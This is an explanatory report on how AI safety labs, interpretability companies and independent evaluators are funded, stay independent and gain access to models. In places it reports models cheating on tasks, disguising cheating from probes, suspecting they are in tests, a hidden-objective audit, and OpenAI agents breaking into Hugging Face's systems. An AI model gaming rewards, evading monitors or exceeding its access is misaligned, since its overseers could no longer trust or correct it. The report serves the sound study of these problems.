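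Bengio also wants companies, governments and AI lab employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. That would give LawZero time to catch up, but LawZero can't rely on others to agree. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledges that even a successful method wouldn't be enough, because the wrong people could misuse it. He therefore wants strong governance alongside the technical work.

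### From $30 million to C$300 million

LawZero began with about US$30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Its early backers included the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Gates Foundation later made a major grant. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support the lab, which planned to grow to more than 200 staff.

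On September 16, 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million, or more than C$160 million. These shares total slightly more than the announced maximum, possibly because of rounding or the exchange rate.

The money will pay for more researchers and for dedicated computers in Canada, which LawZero will set up with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero will also open an office in Berlin. A staff of 200 at an average of C$200,000 each would cost C$40 million a year, before computing costs. The grant could therefore support a large research group for several years, but it couldn't match the leading developers' spending on computing.

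The announcement by LawZero (2026) lists no conditions or payment schedule, and "up to" means the final amount could be lower. The computers in Canada and the office in Germany will benefit the two funders, but the announcement doesn't specify whether either government required them.

### Public money and national sovereignty

LawZero has said it is a nonprofit so that it can be "insulated from market and government pressures", BetaKit reported when it covered the government funding. Nonprofit status alone can't protect it from those pressures, since a funder can still stop paying.

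Public money lets LawZero spend years on research without selling a product, and neither government has an obvious commercial reason to want a favourable judgment of a particular company's model. Depending on two governments is also safer than depending on one, but each provides about half of the new money, so losing either would force LawZero to cut its plans sharply.

Ministers' public support could put pressure on LawZero by making it awkward to report that Scientist AI doesn't work. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and industry minister Mélanie Joly spoke of helping Canadian industries compete. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, welcomed greater "technological sovereignty", a phrase Bengio also used in his statement.

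LawZero also wants AI to be a global public good. This fits with national sovereignty if Canada and Germany mainly want computers and expertise at home, but not if they want to decide who may use the resulting model. Bengio's call to stop building ever more capable systems may also conflict with the ministers' hopes for economic growth, particularly if Scientist AI becomes powerful enough to compete with companies' models.

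Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs LawZero's independent board. LawZero's directors and advisers include former prime ministers Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. They can refuse a government's request, but refusing will be harder if the next payment depends on agreeing. LawZero could support its claim to be insulated from such pressure by publishing the funding agreements, especially any terms on who owns the results and when a government may withdraw.

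### What LawZero publishes

LawZero has published the July paper in full, including its proofs, replies to objections and proposed tests, so other researchers can check the theorem and challenge its assumptions without access to LawZero's computers. They can't build a Scientist AI from the paper alone, because it leaves important parts of the system, such as the labelling method, to be designed.

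If LawZero trains a capable model, it will have to decide whether to release the weights. Releasing them would let outsiders test the model's honesty and use it to check other systems without relying on LawZero or the two governments. But attackers could search their own copies for harmful actions that the guardrail approves, and developers could retrain the model with rewards for consequences, which would remove the main protection in LawZero's design.

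## Goodfire and Anthropic: the same research inside companies

Goodfire and Anthropic do research much like that of the nonprofits, but their investors hope for a share of any profit, while LawZero's funders won't get one. Goodfire sells interpretability methods to organisations that build or adapt AI models. Anthropic sells its own model, Claude, and has a team that studies what happens inside it. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so they have a public purpose but still belong to their stockholders.

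### Goodfire's investors and products

Goodfire raised $7 million in its first funding round and $50 million in April 2025. Menlo Ventures led the second round, and Anthropic also invested. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called interpretability research "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable. In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million, about 22 times Transluce's 2024 income, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

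Goodfire's main product is Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, chief technology officer Dan Balsam said a subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers five to ten experiments a week. Goodfire doesn't yet make much money from individual subscriptions, but it also has contracts worth millions of dollars. Silico runs only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, is also one of its suppliers.

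Some of Goodfire's customers want scientific discoveries. The healthcare company Prima Mente has a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, which earlier research had not linked to diagnosis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

Balsam says Goodfire has published nearly all of its research. It has also released some tools, such as the sparse autoencoder described in *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, which lets people edit an image by moving concepts around on a canvas. It keeps Silico proprietary, including its software for studying very large models and the instructions that record its researchers' know-how. In the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, chief executive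 Eric Ho told Booth, "The more people are doing interpretability, the more people will use our platform." Publishing research therefore helps Goodfire's business as long as customers need its software.

### Using probes to reduce false claims

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Reinforcement learning could discourage this by rewarding accurate answers, but a person or a language model with web search is too slow and expensive to check the huge number of answers that training requires.

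Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes instead. A model's activations often contain signs that a claim is doubtful even when the text sounds certain. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer factual questions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and labelled the claims as supported or false. They trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. The system then works as follows:

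1. One probe locates each factual claim in Gemma's answer.
2. A second probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. If it probably is, Gemma receives a new prompt asking it to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
4. A third probe grades withdrawals, and a fourth grades corrections.

The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance, so a correction with a clarity score of zero gets no reward. This makes it harder for Gemma to be rewarded for nonsense that the probe grades highly.

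*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, gives $2,500 as the cost of about 360 training steps. The same money would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on 999 questions set aside for testing. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training prevented about 10 without the probes. Inserting corrections into an answer as Gemma wrote it prevented another 35, partly because later claims no longer built on earlier mistakes. The corrections themselves fixed another 12 or 13.

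In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its February funding announcement, Goodfire credited "interpretability-informed training" with halving a model's hallucinations. But the original Gemma made about 31 percent fewer false claims when given the same monitoring and inserted corrections. The 58 percent reduction also depends on generating 32 possible corrections and choosing the best. Without the probes, the trained model would achieve only the 10 percent reduction. The system is still useful, but training accounts for less of the improvement than the announcement implies.

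### The dispute over training on internal signals

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to design models as well as examine them. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, test it, change the training and try again. McGrath wants them to see what each example would teach the model and choose what it learns. They could then, for instance, train a model on maths solutions written in pirate slang and have it learn the maths without the slang.

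The main objection is another case of Goodhart's law. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects cheating, the model might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat in a way that the probe can't detect. The probe's readings would improve in both cases, so the developer could no longer use them to tell which had happened. Booth reports that training on internal signals is taboo among some researchers for this reason.

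McGrath agrees that simple versions of the method fail in this way. His first proposed fix is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as in the hallucination study. The frozen copy processes the trained model's answer and the probe reads the copy's activations, so the trained model can improve its score only by changing what it writes. In that study, the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations after training.

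His second answer is to use tools that need little compute during training and keep different ones, such as activation oracles, for testing. But he acknowledges that interpretability tools share some assumptions, so they may fail together. He also says developers would need to test any such solution extensively before using it on a frontier model.

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the nonprofit FAR.AI, partly supports Goodfire. It finds that a probe penalty in standard reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage a model to disguise its activations, but can encourage it to write text that fools the probe, typically by adding a justification for cheating. Using a frozen copy of the model doesn't prevent this, because the copy reads the same misleading text. Activations can also drift until a probe stops working, even without a penalty. The study produced honest models when the penalty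 was strong and training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's approach on number puzzles. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target and told the model not to open a file that contained the target itself. The model could also succeed without the file by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

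A correct answer on attempt n earned 0.8 + 0.2/n. The researchers then subtracted up to 0.4 × s, where s is how many standard deviations the probe's reading was above the average for a group of attempts. With the full subtraction, if the model opens the file and answers correctly on the first attempt with an s of 1.5, its reward falls from 1 to 0.4. If it solves the puzzle honestly on the second attempt with an s of −0.5, its reward rises from 0.9 to 1.1.

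Within ten updates of ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15 percent of attempts to opening it every time. With the penalty, it almost never opened the file and solved 96 to 98 percent of the puzzles honestly. Penalising a random direction in the activations had no such effect, so the improvement depended on what the probe detected. The effect also carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which the ordinarily trained model opened 99 percent of the time and the penalised models opened at most 0.4 percent of the time.

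Fel and colleagues then checked whether the original probe could still recognise cheating. When training could directly adjust the activations the probe read, its accuracy fell from 98 to 57 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the other versions it stayed between 87 and 90 percent. A new probe fitted to the trained model was 97 to 98 percent accurate in every version.

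This is good evidence that training on internal signals doesn't always destroy them. But researchers could fit a new probe because they knew which actions were cheating. If a model had a goal that nobody knew about, they wouldn't have labelled examples to fit a probe for it. The puzzles also had an honest solution that was easy to learn. When a model can't get a high reward honestly, evading the probe would increase its reward more.

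Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the method could be a breakthrough, but that its usefulness would depend partly on how much human effort is needed to identify and interpret a model's internal patterns. The tested models were about 1/300 the size of the leading systems. Balsam also calls the evidence mixed, but he opposes a general ban because he sees no plausible way to align models without shaping their training.

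### Reading Claude's activations before release

Anthropic can study the internals of a leading closed model because it owns one. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers examined it with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English.

In one test, Claude learned that an engineer named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. Claude never mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, but the translated activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed awareness of a test more than 5 percent of the time. In most of the 16, Claude almost never mentioned a test in writing.

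The technology site Noqta (2026) reports rates of about 16 percent on tasks involving destructive code and 26 percent on a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1 percent in real conversations that users had agreed to share. This difference makes it less likely that the translations mention tests at random. They could still reflect the artificial wording of a scenario rather than anything Claude had concluded about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they confirmed the audit findings with independent methods.

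Such findings can affect a release decision by changing how much weight developers give to a test. Claude's refusal to blackmail Kyle is weaker evidence about its behaviour in real use if it suspected that Kyle didn't exist. The translations can also help developers fix a model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says they helped its researchers find the training data responsible. Neither example shows that research on models' internals has stopped or delayed a release.

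Anthropic's researchers also practise auditing on models with known faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a hidden objective into a model to see whether an audit would reveal it. Noqta reports that in a later automated test of this kind, AI agents identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when they used the translations, and in less than 3 percent when they didn't.

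Anthropic has released the code for these translators, and Neuronpedia hosts them alongside the circuit tracer and a newer Anthropic tool, the Jacobian Lens. Outsiders can therefore test the methods on open-weight models, but they can't repeat the Opus 4.6 audit because it requires Claude's activations.

### Access, staff and choice of questions

Although Goodfire is a company, it mostly studies open-weight models, as Transluce does, while OpenAI and Anthropic can study their own frontier models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a feature in GPT-4o that became more active when training on bad advice in one subject made the model misbehave in others. Strengthening or weakening the feature changed how badly the model behaved. Goodfire and Transluce may both gain more access to closed models as embedded evaluators, outside testers whose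 access inside a developer is similar to an employee's.

The gap in computing power between Goodfire and the nonprofits may also be smaller than their budgets suggest. Goodfire has repeated one of its methods on Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, but Transluce has worked with trillion-parameter models too. A small nonprofit could afford the training run in the hallucination study.

Goodfire also relies on work published by nonprofits. Fel and colleagues studied why Ai2's Olmo 3 became more likely, during one stage of training, to abandon its answer when a user objected. They searched the examples Ai2 had used in that stage, and a language model judged fewer than 1 percent to be sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples barely helped. Penalising the model for relying on an internal direction linked to sycophancy stopped the increase and kept the training's other benefits. The researchers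 could rule out a simple data problem only because Ai2 had published the data.

Companies have a clear advantage in hiring because nonprofits have no owners and so can't offer staff shares that might become valuable. Goodfire said in its February announcement that some of its staff had left nonprofits they founded. Curt Tigges, whom Anthropic credits as Decode's science lead on the circuit-tracing project, later co-wrote Goodfire's study of neurons. The public can see what Transluce pays its chief executive, but Goodfire doesn't have to publish such figures.

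Their missions overlap, but their funding affects which questions they can easily pursue. Goodfire's mission is to understand and design very capable AI, and a customer will pay it to improve a medical model or reduce false claims. It is less clear who would pay it to compare how rival chatbots treat suicidal users, or to trace hacking attempts to OpenAI's agents. Either study could also upset customers and suppliers. Anthropic could afford to compare the chatbots, but its rivals would have reason to distrust the ranking. Transluce also receives money from developers, so it faces some of this pressure, but it doesn't sell a chatbot that competes with the ones it tests.

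### Publishing bad news

Anthropic has published findings that make its products look worse. The Opus 4.6 audit weakened the evidence from Anthropic's safety tests. The company also disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its activations showed reasoning about how to avoid detection.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a more deliberate example. In a study published in August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. The model, "Hacker Opus", often cheated on tests. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot, except when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This result is worrying for Anthropic because it trains its models with graded tasks.

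Anthropic also has to tell potential investors about serious risks because it has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic warns that AI may soon "dramatically" accelerate progress, as quoted in thezvi's *AI #193*. But an S-1 covers risks to investors, so filing one doesn't require Anthropic to publish every worrying experiment.

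Goodfire's training paper also reports the version that nearly ruined its original probe, and the company has released the code. These examples show that commercial labs can publish unwelcome results, but not how many they keep private. A reputation for candour can also help a company sell products. Nonprofits can withhold information too. Neuronpedia's founder, for example, left out details that Google DeepMind might have wanted to keep private.

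Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that about 70 percent of a sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, he had interpreted only 1.7 percent of the model's neurons. An OpenAI employee predicted that people might remember the work as a major moment in scientific history. But Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind warned in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons can have different effects in combination. thezvi also thought some of the reaction was exaggerated. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it benefits from such enthusiasm, although most of the praise quoted came from people outside the company.

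### The case for doing this research in companies

Companies can try their methods on products that people use and repair the faults they find. McGrath argues that this also gives interpretability a better measure of success: whether the tools made training produce the model researchers wanted, rather than whether an explanation sounds right. Paying customers also test the tools, since they have little reason to renew a contract for ones that don't work. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho also argues for an independent company that works on many kinds of model, from chatbots to models of DNA.

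These are good reasons for companies to do much of the work of improving models, but weaker reasons to let them judge the results. Customers can tell whether a model has become more useful to them, but they may never learn about harm to other people. However careful Anthropic's researchers are, outsiders can't check their measurements of Claude without the company's help. Neither company's legal form requires it to keep publishing its research if that starts to hurt sales.

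Company and nonprofit research can also complement each other. One question in Transluce's WeirdChat catalogue is whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight. Models consistently answered yes. Transluce's researchers had found many such failures without knowing their causes. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a Goodfire researcher traced this one to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Strengthening it corrected the answer, with no side effects that the researcher could find.

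## Transluce's donors and the rules for independent evaluators

Anthropic employees provided 32 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and OpenAI employees another 6 percent. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, all of this came from the employees' personal holdings as unrestricted donations. The lab received no revenue from AI companies themselves. Transluce tests both companies' models, so it is a good case for asking whether a nonprofit can be independent of the companies it examines.

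The policy lists percentages but not dollar amounts. In late 2025, Transluce was trying to raise $11 million. If its 2025 revenue equaled that target, the two groups gave about $3.5 million and $660,000. Its 2025 tax return should show the actual total.

### The late-2025 appeal

Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of the $11 million through Manifund, where Neuronpedia's team also applied for grants. It planned to divide the money roughly as follows:

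| Purpose | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing research, including new engineers and ten times as much computing | 60% |
| Testing new models and urgent risks, such as those to children and mental health | 15% |
| Governance, including evaluation standards and advice to governments | 10% |
| New research, such as how groups of AI systems fail | 10% |
| Overhead | 5% |

Donors' interests matter most for the 15 percent, because those studies judge particular companies' products. A donor has less to gain from influencing a general tool, and outsiders can inspect the tools that Transluce publishes.

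About a fifth of Transluce's funding was earned revenue. The lab reports no revenue from developers in 2025, so the developers that use Docent apparently didn't contribute to that share. Transluce works as a contractor for the EU AI Office, which oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.

Transluce wants to turn its earned revenue into a sustainable business and use donations for public-interest work that customers wouldn't pay for. If AI developers became paying customers, Transluce would depend on them more directly than it does now. Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind both praised the lab's research in comments under its appeal for donations. They are well qualified to judge it, but they work for companies whose models Transluce tests, which shows how small the field is.

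### The independence policy

Transluce's policy first rules out any funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. This prevents explicit bargains, but staff could still avoid a subject because they expect donors to dislike the results.

Under its policy, Transluce may accept money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations. Every year it must publish the share of its revenue that comes from them. If a developer pays for an evaluation, both sides must disclose the payment, even when the developer uses the results only to satisfy a regulator. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 3, 2026, when it last updated the policy. It may also accept free computing, which it must disclose in the research that uses it.

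Transluce's employees, board members and supervised contractors must report conflicts of interest when they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to inform the public. Nobody who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it may evaluate its systems. Interests held through a spouse or dependant also count, but the policy doesn't specify how large an interest must be to be significant. Transluce itself holds no equity in developers or other assets tied directly to their value.

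When Transluce publishes results about a system, it must also disclose relevant funding from the developer, its immediate competitors and employees of any of these companies. The rule includes competitors because Anthropic employees, for example, might welcome a harsh report on ChatGPT as well as a gentle one on Claude.

The policy counts donors as "developer employees" only if they work for a developer when they make the gift. If an engineer leaves Anthropic in June with $20 million in shares and gives Transluce $1 million in July, her gift doesn't count towards the 32 percent, although she still has the same financial interest in Anthropic. A gift from an investor who never worked there wouldn't count either. The share of revenue from people with a stake in developers could therefore be higher than 38 percent.

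The rule against equity has a similar weakness. Transluce owns no Anthropic shares, but its donors may, and they can afford to give more when the shares rise. If Anthropic lost half its value and its employees halved their gifts, Transluce's revenue would fall by 16 percent. A single critical report is unlikely to halve a company's value, so losing donors' goodwill is probably the greater risk.

That risk depends on how many donors there are. One person who gave 32 percent of the lab's revenue would have far more influence than 50 people who gave the same amount between them. Transluce could address these gaps by publishing the number of donors from each company, the size of the largest gift and the share that came from former employees.

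### Whether donors can capture an evaluator

Donors can influence a lab without asking for anything. Researchers decide which models to examine, which results deserve a full report and how strongly to word them. If they need the same donors next year, they may unconsciously make choices that are slightly more favorable to those donors. Recusal doesn't help, because everyone at the lab depends on its income. Outsiders can recheck published studies, but that doesn't address the studies the lab never started.

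Transluce's published findings show no clear bias, though there are too few of them to tell whether donors have affected its choice of subjects. Its reports on o3's invented actions and on rogue agents embarrassed OpenAI, whose employees gave Transluce less than a fifth as much as Anthropic's employees did. A suspicious reader could see this as favoring Anthropic. But OpenAI has confirmed that some of those agents were its own, and Transluce's mental health evaluation included poor results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

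Transluce's defenders can point out that Anthropic's managers could cancel a company contract after a bad report but don't control their employees' personal donations. Employees who fund outside evaluation of their company may also believe the company needs it. And 62 percent of the lab's revenue came from other sources, so it could probably survive without these donors, though with fewer staff.

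METR's example weakens the argument that evaluators have no choice but to take such money. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than six times Transluce's target.

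But METR depends on developers in other ways. It acknowledges that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with companies because they let it work with unreleased models and use their products without paying the full cost of computing. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only OpenAI can provide access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would bring together the first members. With a shared fund, a company couldn't punish an evaluator by withholding payment. But if the companies chose the fund's managers, evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. The fund also wouldn't give evaluators access to models.

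### AEF-1

On December 4, 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard for their working conditions called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded the forum and chairs it.

AEF-1 sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence, and includes a checklist about the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (requirement 2.3), which is one reason Transluce has one. It also requires them to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find (requirement 5.4).

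Transluce's disclosure policy distinguishes security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. If Transluce finds a security vulnerability in a public system, such as a prompt that gets past all of a model's safeguards, it will generally tell the developer first. It will usually publish within 60 days unless both sides agree to a longer period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. For behavioural flaws such as flattery or deception, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer. Publishing immediately may help people choose a safer product, and there may be no quick fix to wait for.

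Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, filled in the checklist for its evaluation of OpenAI's Astra before release. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, and SecureBio got four, so it narrowed its work.

Readers could therefore learn from the checklist that the evaluation was rushed, but it didn't get SecureBio more time. No law requires developers to accept AEF-1, and an evaluator who insists on 20 days may get no access. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The EU's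 AI Act recommends outside evaluations for large developers but doesn't require them.

AEF-1 still makes bad conditions easier to see and compare. If ten evaluators disclose that they had less than a week for an evaluation, legislators have better evidence that the problem is widespread. But the evaluators wrote the standard themselves and report on their own compliance. Transluce helped set the rules by which others will judge its independence.

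### The case for working inside developers

Even with 20 days to test a finished model, evaluators would miss some important risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. First, developers use models internally long before releasing them, and a model could already do harm during that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Third, models may detect that they are being tested. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees.

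METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under much tighter restrictions in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the model, its unedited written reasoning, and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication.

Pressure for better access grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses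 often left out key details or were wrong. Software that reads transcripts, such as Docent, can help with this much material, but the investigators also needed more time to check its findings.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which called on all leading AI companies to do the same. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed it. Later that month six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

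None of this settled what employee-like access means. In October, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The arrangements that followed differ widely by that measure.

### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working with nearly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They have company computers, office space and internal tools, and they can examine incidents and safety practices as well as models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

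METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among them. METR may describe what kind of information it had to remove and whether it agrees with the decision. So if Anthropic used a redaction to hide an embarrassing result, METR could alert readers without revealing the redacted information.

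Anthropic gives its evaluators one of three levels of access. METR is the only organisation at the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But its first embedded evaluator, in September, was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this possible conflict. Transluce has to disclose gifts from individual employees, so it would be odd to expect less of a developer's commercial partner.

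Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. The comparison is fair as far as access goes, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while bank inspectors have legal powers and a bank can't ask them to leave.

### OpenAI's four pilots

A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations' tasks and terms differ, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describe.

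| Evaluator | Subject | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with employees |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
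| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four subjects matter, but each evaluator sees only part of the company. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader assessment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR has a much broader role at Anthropic, where its reports can cover the company's safety practices.

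Goodfire's role is the hardest to describe as independent evaluation. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which is another conflict of interest. These ties give the public less reason to treat Goodfire's research as an outside check, though they don't make it less useful to OpenAI.

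OpenAI also has more control over what the evaluators publish than Anthropic has over METR. It sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so OpenAI could ask for most of the evidence to be removed. It can also ask evaluators to delay publication. It can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

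Apollo's terms also restrict how it can use conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

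Evaluators may not hear about such problems. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.

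Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three safety employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

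OpenAI replied to its critics that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can request formal statements about what they have learned informally. The industry has no agreed standard, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published proposed minimum conditions two months earlier. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator. Some variation makes sense because the tasks differ, but it also makes it harder for evaluators to insist on the best terms any of them has obtained.

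### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce's pilot was due to begin in early December 2026. Its staff will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They will have access to a handful of models, the models' unedited reasoning, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and they can use some of Transluce's own tools. Transluce says this is not employee-like access.

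OpenAI pays for the computing, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. These disclosures guard against a misleadingly favorable report. If Transluce asks for the results of ten tests and gets seven, readers will learn that three are missing, but not what those results were.

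The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious problem. Apollo's case for embedding evaluators rests partly on the danger from models that companies use internally before releasing them. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but it can't tell the public whether that model deceives people or evades its monitors. Transluce's usual disclosure policy doesn't override the ban, because it makes an exception for binding agreements with developers.

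The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety independently of the company's managers. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. This gives people outside management a chance to act on a worrying result, but the committee is still part of the organisation being examined.

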